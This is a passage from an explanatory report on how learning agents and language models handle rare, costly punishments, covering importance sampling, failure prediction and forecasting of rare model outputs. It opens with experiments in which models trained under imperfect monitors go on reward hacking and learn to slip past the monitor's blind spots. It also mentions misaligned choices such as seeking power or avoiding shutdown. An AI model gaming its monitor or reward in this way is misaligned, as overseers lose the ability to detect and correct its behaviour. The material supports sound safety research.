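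Real monitors did worse than this calculation suggests. Wong and colleagues tried a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and a larger language model that judged the answers. Both were at least as accurate before training as some of the simulated monitors, yet most runs that used them to impose penalties still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that were 70 and 90 per cent accurate did as well or better. A model cannot exploit random errors, but a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of answer, which training can then reinforce. In three runs examined more closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Becker's calculation assumes that the enforcer sets the probability of punishment, but here the learner's own behaviour lowered it.

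Wong and colleagues then varied the penalty's severity, setting it at half, one or two times the reward for a correct program, and its frequency, by changing the threshold at which the monitor raised a flag. Light and infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. The model learned to hack despite them, without first learning to avoid the monitor. Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but when they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving almost only incorrect answers.

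They advise lowering the threshold so that the monitor catches more hacks, even though it will also raise more false alarms. This favours frequent punishment over severe punishment, but the experiments never made punishment rarer while holding the expected penalty constant. The monitor also checked every answer, and the penalties were of the same order of magnitude as the ordinary rewards, so the experiments were far from testing a punishment of 2,000 given once in 1,000 tries.

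They tested the advice on two other tasks, together with easier training problems and a more capable judge. In a medical task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, these changes reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw, with no loss of performance. In a task where the model wrote short biographies, the original judge had not made it invent fewer facts, but the improved version stopped it from inventing any. Most of the improvement came from the lower threshold and the better judge.

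## Oversampling rare punishments during training

A simulator can make accidents happen more often in training than they naturally would. If a crash follows a manoeuvre once in 1,000 tries, the designer can make the simulator produce one in half of them. Without a correction, this would teach the agent to treat crashes as 500 times as common as they are. Importance sampling corrects the average reward by weighting each simulated outcome by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator.

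Suppose the simulator punishes the risky action with probability 0.5. A punishment then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so it counts as 2,000 × 0.002 = 4. Half of the tries contain a punishment, and the expected penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2, as before. But the variance falls from 3,996 to

0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4.

A standard error of 0.5 now takes 4/0.5² = 16 samples instead of 16,000. (This leaves the constant +1 out of the weighting. If the learner weights the whole reward, unpunished tries have a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and the number rises to 36.)

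For any simulated probability q, the variance of the weighted penalty is

(pL)² × (1 − q) / q.

At q = 0.9, two samples are enough. At q = 1, the variance is zero because every try brings a weighted penalty of exactly 2, which is the flat charge discussed in the previous section. Setting q below the true probability is worse than leaving the simulator unchanged. If the simulated punishment were ten times rarer than the real one, each simulated one would count as 20,000, and the agent would need 160,000 samples.

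If the penalty is fixed and known, the designer can multiply p by L without simulating anything. Oversampling is useful when the designer has to run the simulator to find out how large the penalty is. For the power-law penalties from earlier, capped at one million, simulating a punishment in every try reduces the number of tries needed for a standard error of 0.5 from about 270,000 to about 250. Without the cap, the variance remains infinite because the punishment sizes have infinite variance, so the designer would also have to oversample the largest punishments.

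### What the designer has to know

The method requires a simulator with an adjustable accident rate, the true probability of the accident, and a designer who knows which event to oversample.

Any error in the assumed probability carries over to the estimate. Suppose the designer believes the punishment follows once in 2,500 tries when it actually follows once in 1,000. The expected penalty is then calculated as 0.8, and the risky action appears to be worth +0.2. Further simulation only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Measuring the probability takes as many real tries as before, so oversampling saves data only if the probability comes from another source.

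Knowing which event to oversample can be harder. Designers can make a simulator delete databases more often only if they already realise that the shortcut might delete one. If the simulator produces the event but gets its consequences wrong, oversampling will give a precise estimate of the wrong penalty.

### Adapting the sampling rate

Frank and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea. In their model, each step is either normal or, with a small probability ε, a rare event. The next state depends on the agent's action in a normal step, but only on the current state in a rare event, so the agent can at most prepare for the event. The algorithm is given ε and can change the rate of rare events in the simulator, but it needs no other information about how the environment works.

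It estimates the value of a fixed policy by temporal-difference learning, with an importance weight on each update. For every state it also keeps two running averages. T is the contribution of rare events to the state's value, and U is the contribution of normal steps. It then simulates rare events with probability

|T| / (|T| + |U|),

within limits that keep both cases occurring. The rate starts at one half and changes as the averages do.

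For an agent that always takes the risky action, T is 0.001 × (−1,999), or about −2, and U is about +1. The algorithm would therefore simulate a punishment in two thirds of tries. After weighting, a punished try counts as −3 and an unpunished one as +3, which gives the correct average of −1. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 32 tries. If T and U had the same sign, every weighted try would have the same value, so a single try would give the correct average.

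Frank and colleagues first tested the algorithm on randomly generated chains of ten normal states, each of which led to a rare state with probability 0.001. A normal step gave a reward of about 1 and the rare event gave about 10,000, so the rare event contributed about ten times as much to the average reward as the normal steps did. The rare event was a reward rather than a punishment because one of the competing methods requires positive rewards.

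Ordinary temporal-difference learning received 2,300 real steps for every step counted, which is enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one rare event. Over 5,000 counted steps it used 11.5 million real ones, but its average error over 70 runs was still larger than the new algorithm's. The new algorithm also did almost as well as an older method that has to know and control every transition probability.

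The second test simulated ten years of a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The policy built only one route between any two cities, so any link failure cut off part of the network, and it added capacity when a link was 90 per cent full. Each link failed about once in four years and stayed down for about 12 hours. The penalty for an hour of undelivered traffic was 200 times the reward for delivering the same traffic for a day.

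The weighted estimate of the policy's value converged quickly. The ordinary estimate fluctuated widely over 2,000 simulated decades and reached the same value only in longer runs. The algorithm settled on a daily failure probability of 0.155, as if each link failed every 54 days.

The true failure probability that Frank and colleagues report for this test looks wrong. They put the daily chance that at least one of the nine links fails at 0.00896, but if each link fails independently once in 1,460 days on average, the chance is about 0.0062. If the weights had been calculated from the higher figure and the failures simulated at the lower one, the estimated cost of failures would have been about 45 per cent too high. Ordinary learning, which uses no weights, reached the same value as the weighted method, so the weights and the simulation probably used the same probability.

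### Learning what to oversample

The network test had one obvious danger, and the designers knew how to produce it. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) addresses cases where designers lack this knowledge. A designer may know that a tornado can destabilise a helicopter, but not whether tornadoes affect which policy is best or how to make the simulator generate one. The method requires only a set of environment variables, such as wind speed and friction, and the true distribution of each.

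OFFER alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy using a policy gradient that weights each episode by its importance weight. The second changes the distribution of the environment variables to reduce the variance of that gradient. Unlike Frank and colleagues, who evaluated a fixed policy, OFFER changes the policy while it is still learning what to oversample.

Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one episode in 100, they shifted the landscape, which changed when the car should reverse, and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. An ordinary policy gradient learned to handle the normal landscape, but its overall score barely improved because almost all of the expected penalty came from the shifted one. OFFER raised the probability of the shifted landscape to about 0.8 and reduced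 the overall penalty substantially, but it learned the normal landscape more slowly.

In another version, the agent could not tell which landscape it was in. OFFER then sampled the shifted landscape with a probability of about 0.9. After a slow start, it matched the ordinary method on normal episodes too, because the two landscapes were similar enough for skill in one to help in the other. These rates are plausible because, if the landscapes differ only in the size of their penalties, the shifted one contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every 0.99 from the normal one, and Frank and colleagues' rule would give 0.91.

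OFFER also worked when the landscape shifted only if two variables were both switched on, with two less important variables as distractions. It raised the probability of switching on each of the two that mattered, while the probabilities for the others varied from run to run. In the last test, a simulated robot arm occasionally had a wall close by and received a large penalty for hitting it. The agent trained with OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the ordinary policy gradient failed to solve the task.

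OFFER still has to find the danger itself. Its update raises the probability of conditions it has already sampled that produced large gradients. Until the first rare episode, it can only favour some ordinary conditions over others, which may make the rare one even rarer. This mattered little at one episode in 100, but it could matter a lot at one in a million. The search is easier if the danger grows gradually with some variable. For example, strong gusts may produce larger gradients than a breeze, which would shift sampling towards tornadoes.

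### Failures of weaker agents

Agents fail often early in training, and *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses those failures to predict where the finished agent will fail. The researchers trained a network to estimate the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a road or the initial posture of a simulated humanoid, and from the stage of training that the example came from. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

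| | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, with predictor | Driving, random testing | Driving, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the search from an expected 77 hours to six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor. A simpler method, which replays the starting conditions that led to failure in training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes. For one of the five humanoid agents, this simpler method found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others.

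Estimating the failure rate requires importance weights. If a starting condition x occurs with probability p(x) and leads to failure with probability f(x), the lowest variance comes from choosing it with a probability proportional to

p(x) × √f(x).

The square root appears because a dangerous start does not always end in failure, so the agent must try it repeatedly to estimate its failure probability, f. When f is small, the standard deviation of the outcome (failure or no failure) is about √f. Relative to how often each start occurs naturally, a start that fails once in 100 episodes therefore gets ten times as many tests as one that fails once in 10,000.

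This approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. An agent that fails 1,000 times as often then provides 1,000 times as many examples of difficult starts. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of the finished agent's weakness does no harm, because only the relative risk of the starts affects the sampling.

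If training removes one kind of failure and creates another, the predictor may steer the tests away from the new kind. The estimated failure rate will then usually be too low, but it will be far too high on the rare occasions when a test finds such a failure, because that failure is given a very large weight. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* suggests running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't protect against a new kind of failure that is too rare for random tests to find.

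The predictor could not help with the running example, because every try of the risky action has the same chance of punishment and so there are no dangerous starts to find. The experiments also concern testing. Their experimenters suggest feeding the failures back into training but do not try it. (Forecasts of rare failures in language models belong to the next section.)

### Restarting in risky situations

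A simulator that can save and restore its state allows a different kind of oversampling, in which the agent can begin an episode in the middle of a dangerous situation. After the restart, every event has its natural probability, so an agent that learns a separate value for each state needs no importance weights.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RARE. The agent stores states that are unfamiliar or have inconsistent value estimates. At regular intervals, the method runs simulations from each stored state to measure how well the current policy does. It then estimates the regret, the gap between that result and the best result so far from similar states. RARE starts more training episodes from states with high regret, or gives their data more weight in training.

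Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, where a car must cross a grid without hitting a wall and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail at random. On one map, the trained agent reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.50 for an ordinary deep Q-network. On another map, RARE did about as well as the ordinary methods. The averages leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal, so they may overstate how well the less reliable methods perform.

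Using regret instead of the raw failure rate also helped. On a map with a narrow passage, bad luck made some crashes unavoidable. The version that used the raw failure rate kept returning to the passage after there was little left to learn there.

Restarting episodes in a risky situation gives the agent more chances to try the risky action, but does not make punishment more likely on each try. If the situation arises in 1 per cent of episodes, starting every episode there gives the agent 100 times as many chances, yet the punishment still follows only once in 1,000 tries. Failures in Racetrack were never rare in this sense, because even the best agent on that map failed to reach the goal about a quarter of the time.

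Restarts can reduce the number of tries that a small p requires if the accident happens in stages. Suppose a car skids in one try in ten, loses control in a tenth of skids, and crashes in a tenth of those cases, so the probability of a crash is again 0.001. The designer can save the simulator's state at each skid and restart from there to estimate the chance of losing control, then restart from each loss of control to estimate the chance of a crash. Statisticians call this technique importance splitting. With about 430 tries per stage, or 1,300 in all, the designer can estimate the crash probability to within a relative error of 25 per cent, which would take 16,000 tries without restarts. This calculation assumes that all skids are equally dangerous, and likewise all losses of control.

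### Long episodes

If a simulator changes the probabilities at every step, the importance weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose an episode consists of 20 risky actions, each with the usual 0.001 probability of a penalty of 2,000. The expected penalty per episode is 40, so a standard error of 10 is again a relative error of 25 per cent. The table gives the number of episodes needed to reach that error when the learner weights each episode as a whole.

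| Simulated probability of punishment per step | Episodes for a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (the true value) | 800 |
| 0.01 | 78 |
| 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 810,000 |

A probability of 0.5 worked well for a single decision, but here it is 1,000 times worse than no oversampling. In reality, episodes with exactly one punishment account for 98 per cent of the expected penalty. Oversampling at 0.5 per step makes these episodes rare. The simulator produces one only about once in 52,000 episodes, and gives it a weight of about 1,000. Most simulated episodes contain around ten punishments, which practically never happens in reality, so their weights are close to zero. Simulating about one punishment per episode works best here.

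A learner can avoid multiplying so many weights in several ways. In this example the punishments do not affect one another, so the learner could weight each step separately, and even at 0.5 per step a single episode would be enough. Temporal-difference learning can also use one weight at a time, because each update covers one step. But when Frank and colleagues extended their algorithm to large state spaces, they had to multiply the weights along the episode, which they warn can cause high variance. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* changes only the starting conditions, and the first mountain car tests of OFFER change a single variable per episode, so both use one weight per episode.

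Multiplying weights is harmless if the simulated probabilities are exactly right. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent that learns to make the agent fail. At each step, the opponent makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to how much it raises the estimated probability of failure. If those estimates were perfect, every simulated episode would end in failure and the product of its weights would equal the true failure probability, so one episode would be enough. But the method is still trying to find those estimates, so it has to learn them and the disturbances together.

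In a small grid world with moving lava and a failure probability of about 0.004, Xu and colleagues' estimate settled after about 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 for ordinary sampling. That is about 35 times fewer episodes, but only about nine times fewer simulated steps, because the episodes with an opponent were longer. The estimates also varied about half as much between runs.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* how such a method can fail without any visible sign. They estimated how often a controller drops a balanced pendulum under random pushes in 20-step episodes. The true rate was about 2 in 100,000, so ordinary sampling with 50,000 simulated episodes would produce only one failure on average, and its average error was about 100 per cent.

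Their best method reduced this error to about 10 per cent, which is roughly the uncertainty of the reference value, estimated from about 100 failures in five million episodes. But when the method learned only one pattern of continuous pushes, its estimates were about 51 per cent too low. They differed by only about 2 percentage points between repetitions, so anyone who judged them by their consistency would have trusted them. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and each run had found only one of the two. Learning two patterns at once largely solved the problem, but Corso and colleagues knew that there were two ways to fall. A designer who does not know how many kinds of failure exist cannot tell when the search is complete. In early trials, their methods also failed when each step involved many variables.

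### Oversampling while the policy changes

A good sampling rate depends on the policy, which changes during training. Lam and Meesena call this the "curse of circularity" because finding a good decision requires good oversampling, which in turn requires knowing the decision. The usual remedy, which OFFER also uses, is to adjust the sampling rate and the policy together. Lam and Meesena show that this can fail even if the oversampling gives excellent estimates at every step.

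The failure comes from the size of the gradient. The probability of a rare event can change exponentially as the decision changes, so the gradient may be thousands of times larger at a risky decision than at a safe one. Training with a small learning rate takes a very long time to reach the solution, but with a larger one, the first update may go far past the solution into a region where the gradient is so small that returning also takes a very long time.

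Lam and Meesena illustrate this with the problem of finding a threshold that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with a tiny probability. When the estimate starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.00001 makes slow progress. A rate of 0.0001 overshoots the solution, sending the estimate to about 5.4 in one step. The gradient beyond the solution is at most 1, so each later step brings the estimate back by no more than about 0.0001. Higher rates overshoot much further. When the estimate starts at 10, well on the safe side, training converges with a suitable learning rate.

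They call this a safe start, and prove that combining it with good oversampling avoids the explosion in the number of samples. Without oversampling, training from the same safe start needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable.

For an agent, this would mean starting with a cautious policy and relaxing it. Greenberg and colleagues' schedule for CVaR does nearly the opposite, but it addresses a lack of successful examples, while the problem here is an enormous gradient in the risky region. A cautious agent could still lack successful examples if it never tries anything profitable. Lam and Meesena tested their method on investment portfolios and image classifiers rather than on agents, so how to combine the two approaches is an open question.

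### Decisions with very different stakes

The same weighting can help when some decisions matter far more than others. Suppose one decision in 1,000 has a stake of 1,000 and the rest have a stake of 1. The two kinds matter about equally in total, but ordinary training rarely samples the high-stakes kind and makes a huge update when it does. A designer can oversample the high-stakes decisions until they make up half of training and scale their rewards down to match. After weighting, every decision has a stake of about 2, and each kind still contributes its correct share of the total.

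Keeping rewards on one scale also reduces the harm from clipping and normalisation. In the earlier groups of eight risky and eight safe answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation favoured the risky action, with an average sum of +7.9. If the simulator punishes half of the risky answers and each punishment counts as 4, the average sum falls to about −2.6 and the update favours the safe action. Nearly every group now contains several punishments, so the division no longer masks the penalty's effect.

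Some high-stakes decisions are so rare that even a deliberate search finds only a few. Training on ordinary decisions may help with the rare ones if the two kinds are similar. Otherwise the agent has to learn from very few examples, and no general method exists for that.

A more basic objection is that the designer has to recognise high-stakes decisions before their consequences occur in order to oversample them. Until the first punishment, the risky action looks like a decision with a stake of 1. The designer could wait for a very large loss, then scale it down and recreate that situation more often. This would spare the agent most of the 16 punishments needed for an accurate estimate at the natural rate, but the agent would still need 1,000 tries on average to encounter the first one.

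## Learning about a punishment before it occurs

An agent can shorten that wait if it can learn about the danger from something other than the punishment, such as the smaller, far more common mishaps that precede many accidents.

### Warning signs

The car from the previous section crashes once in 1,000 tries, after three steps (a skid, a loss of control and the crash itself) that each have a probability of 0.1. Each step is common enough to estimate separately. With 100 trials of each step, 300 in all, the product of the three estimates has a relative error of about 52 per cent, and the chance that any step never occurs is below one in 10,000. But in 300 complete tries, the car has a 74 per cent chance of never crashing.

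The saving depends on where the observations begin. If 16,000 tries all begin with ordinary driving, they produce about 1,600 skids, 160 losses of control and 16 crashes. Multiplying the three observed fractions gives

(1,600/16,000) × (160/1,600) × (16/160) = 16/16,000,

which is just the frequency of crashes. The intermediate counts cancel, so splitting the accident into steps has gained nothing. It helps only if the agent also has experience of skids and losses of control that began in some other way, such as on other roads or from a simulator's saved states.

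Suppose an agent has already learned on other roads that one skid in 100 ends in a crash with a reward of −2,000, so a skid has an expected value of −20. It now tries a new manoeuvre that gives a reward of +1 and causes a skid once in ten tries. The manoeuvre's expected value is 1 − (0.1 × 20) = −1, and the agent can learn this by counting skids. The standard deviation per try is 6 when it counts skids and 63 when it counts crashes, so it needs 144 tries instead of 16,000 to reach a standard error of 0.5. There is an 87 per cent chance that those 144 tries include no crash.

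This assumes that a skid is equally dangerous however it began. If the new manoeuvre causes skids at a higher speed, the agent will underestimate the danger until it has seen enough of those skids end badly.

### Temporal-difference learning and rare events

Temporal-difference learning uses warning signs automatically because each update includes the estimated value of the next state. After a skid, the estimate for the manoeuvre moves towards 1 − 20 = −19, whether or not the car then crashes. Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the total rewards of complete episodes, lowers the estimate only when a crash follows.

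Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, worked out how large this advantage can be. They studied least-squares temporal-difference learning, which collects short stretches of experience, counts how often each state leads to another, and solves linear equations for the values that fit those counts.

Their first theorem limits the relative error of the result. If rewards come only at the end of a run and the agent has a large number M of one-step observations, the squared relative error is at most about 1/M times the sum, over all pairs of different states k and l, of

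S(k, l) / (μ(k) × Q(k, l)²).

Here S(k, l) is the probability of stepping directly from k to l, and μ(k) is the share of observations that start in k. Q(k, l) is the probability of reaching l from k by any route before returning to k or ending the run elsewhere.

Suppose a third of the car's observations start at each stage. Each dangerous step then contributes 0.1/(⅓ × 0.1²) = 30, and the sum is about 99. Reaching a relative error of 25 per cent therefore takes at most about 1,600 observations. The exact calculation gives about 1,300, while Monte Carlo estimation from the first stage takes 16,000.

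If the punishment follows the action in one step, there is no other route to it, so Q equals p and the term for the punishment is at least p/p² = 1/p. The guarantee is then no better than for Monte Carlo estimation, and the two methods give the same estimate, the share of tries that brought a punishment. This applies to the agent in the running example, because nothing distinguishes the one bad try in 1,000 from the others until the punishment arrives.

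The second theorem concerns tasks with many states. It shows that the number of observations needed for a given relative error grows no faster than the cube of the number of states, n, even in tasks where Monte Carlo estimation needs exponentially many. It has three conditions:

1. Every state in which the run is still going supplies at least some fixed multiple of 1/n of the starting points.
2. From each of these states, the agent can reach every other state through steps whose probabilities stay above a fixed level as n grows.
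3. Direct jumps between distant states are very unlikely. Their probability falls at least as fast as e^(−βd²), where d is the number of ordinary steps between the states and β is a positive constant.

Small errors in the step probabilities build up less than might be expected during the long wait for a rare event, because the error in a counted frequency is smaller when the step is rarer. The standard analysis of linear equations predicts very large errors because it is based on the worst possible mistakes in the step probabilities.

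Cheng and Weare tested the method on chains of 20, 40 and 80 states, where each step moves at most one place. The chain tends to stay near its middle or one of its ends, and the time it takes to leave the middle grows exponentially with the number of states. They estimated the average time to reach either end and the probability of reaching the far end first. In both tests, the squared relative error grew more slowly than n³ for temporal-difference learning and exponentially for Monte Carlo estimation.

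These observations started equally often in every state between the ends. When Cheng and Weare drew the starting points from the chain's natural long-run behaviour, which rarely visits the states between the middle and the ends, the error of temporal-difference learning grew exponentially too. With 80 states, the method usually gave no estimate. An agent that begins every episode in the same safe place is closer to this case than to the favourable one with evenly spread starting points.

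The theorems also apply only to a fixed policy with values stored in a table, not to a neural network. The more common form of temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimates after each observation, can converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to arrive.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Anyone who can read a language model's token probabilities can also calculate the probability of an answer that the model has never given. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If that probability is one in a million, calculating it takes one pass through the model, while a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer takes about three million samples.

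Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict what a model will do over far more queries than a developer can test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
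2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. It implies that the logarithm of the highest probability is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest elicitation probability is e^(−10), or 0.00005, among 100 queries and e^(−8), or 0.0003, among 1,000, the factor is 0.8 and the forecast for 100,000 queries is e^(−5.12), or about 0.006.

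The main tests used Claude models from 2024 and queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 per cent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude.

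Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. They made up 34 per cent of these forecasts, compared with 72 per cent of the forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the real risk is higher. To measure the behaviour more broadly, Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. These broader forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but needed far more computation.

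Another test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions given to the model. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. Developers most need a forecast when none of the test instructions has yet made the misaligned choice the model's most likely answer, and for those questions the error rose to 0.14.

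The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so a forecast based on a trial release may fail if users change their queries in response to the model's answers or use the model in new ways. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the method to agents. It splits the training tasks into a small set for forecasting and a large set that stands in for deployment, and trains the agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

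### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

Even for a single query, a model can occasionally give a bad answer that it rarely produces. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to get around that training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

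Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. They changed the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the changed model and weighted the answers to correct for the change. The original and changed models compute the probabilities that set these weights, whereas the designer of a simulated accident needs the true probabilities from another source.

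With 500 samples, the method could estimate the probability of a harmful answer even when it was about one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce an average of 0.05 harmful answers in 500 tries. But even a harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the probability for another.

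*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) looks for warning signs within an answer. The method generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activity. It then copies answers in groups that have few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

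Suppose two of 100 unfinished answers look suspicious, and the method reassigns the samples so that the suspicious group and the rest have 50 each. Each suspicious answer then has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, down from 0.01. The final estimate is correct on average no matter how the method forms the groups, but it is more precise than ordinary sampling only if the groups help predict which answers will end badly.

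In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare inputs instead of rare answers to one input. They fed random text to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

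Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, gave the most accurate estimates. The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better version of this method split each record of activity into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them in every possible way, which turned 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Extrapolation was less accurate, but it can give an estimate even when a search finds no input that produces the token.

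Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in this comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of 0. Wu and Hilton's score cannot handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

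Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and a new method that searches the model's internal activity in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, their method did better than the recombining method in two of the three models and about as well in the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

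*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only a model's answers, not access to its internal activity. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, tries similar prompts and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst one in 1,000.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers. They also tested the ten open models among these for endless repetition. Some estimates took only 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour. The method also requires behaviour that varies in severity, because otherwise the early stages have nothing to select on.

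### From a behaviour to its punishment

All these methods estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way, not how often that behaviour will be punished. For the shortcut that sometimes deletes a database, the expected penalty per answer is

probability of the shortcut × probability of a deletion after it × cost of a deletion.

The expected number of deletions per answer is the probability that the model uses the shortcut multiplied by the probability that a use causes a deletion. A forecast of the model's answers can supply only the first probability. If the model uses the shortcut in one answer in 100, and one use in 1,000 causes a deletion, a million answers will contain about 10,000 uses and ten deletions. The deletion rate depends on the computer system, so the same model would compute the same probability of using the shortcut even if the shortcut were harmless.

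The methods also require someone to decide in advance which outputs matter. Jones and colleagues chose the substances, and Angell and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether an answer was harmful. People won't measure how often the model uses the shortcut if they don't suspect it exists.

If an answer is harmful in itself, such as instructions for making a poison, the developer mainly needs to know how often the model gives it. Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could then train the model to lower the estimated probability of the behaviour. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the behaviour and training on them, which is already common practice. An estimate based on extrapolation could in principle let developers train against the behaviour before anyone has found an example of it.

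### Stated rules

A designer who knows about a danger can also describe it to the model, for example by writing "this shortcut deletes a database once in 1,000 runs." From that probability and the penalty for a deletion, the model can work out that the shortcut is worth −1 without trying it. A model that reads a true statement like this can behave correctly in both the punishing world and the harmless one.

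People use information about the odds of a rare loss. The students who read the odds gambled half as often as those who learned about the gamble by sampling it. But the participants in Erev's experiment came to prefer the gamble even though they knew the odds.

Reward training could have the same effect on a model. Even if the model follows the rule in 99 per cent of its answers, it will use the shortcut about 1,000 times on average before the first deletion. Each unpunished use earns +1 and makes the next one more likely. A rule in the prompt may therefore lose its influence during training unless the rewards also favour following it.

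### Text feedback

Song and colleagues tested whether a model can retain what it learns from written feedback. An eight-billion-parameter model answered a question, a much larger model wrote a critique, and the smaller model tried again. The final test measured the smaller model's first attempts, without a critique.

Song and colleagues compared two ways to make the model retain the lessons. Self-distillation trains the model to give the revised answer in response to the original question. Feedback modelling adds a training objective in which the model predicts the critique. The table shows the percentage of correct first attempts for the puzzles and mathematics problems, and a score out of 10 for writing.

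| Task | GRPO without critiques | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

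On most tasks, showing the model critiques during GRPO training did little to improve its first attempts. It learned to use critiques but not to manage without them. On Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, self-distillation worked less well when the critique included only whether the answer was correct.

None of these tasks had a rare punishment, and if one did, self-distillation could make the model less likely to avoid it. The method reinforces a revised answer if it earns more than the average first attempt. Suppose every first attempt uses the shortcut and earns +1, while the revised answers follow the critique's warning, take the safe action and earn 0. The revised answers then have an advantage of −1, so training makes them less likely even though the critique was right.

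Feedback modelling would preserve the warning, because the model learns to predict the critique regardless of the reward. But this training runs alongside ordinary reward training, which still favours the shortcut until a deletion occurs. With either method, the designer could correct the rewards by subtracting the expected penalty of 2 whenever a critique identifies the shortcut.

A model trained to predict critiques can also critique its own answer when no outside critic is available, and then revise it. This improved results on logic and mathematics, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds. In principle, such a model could detect a shortcut in its draft and remove it.

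### Do stated rules carry over?

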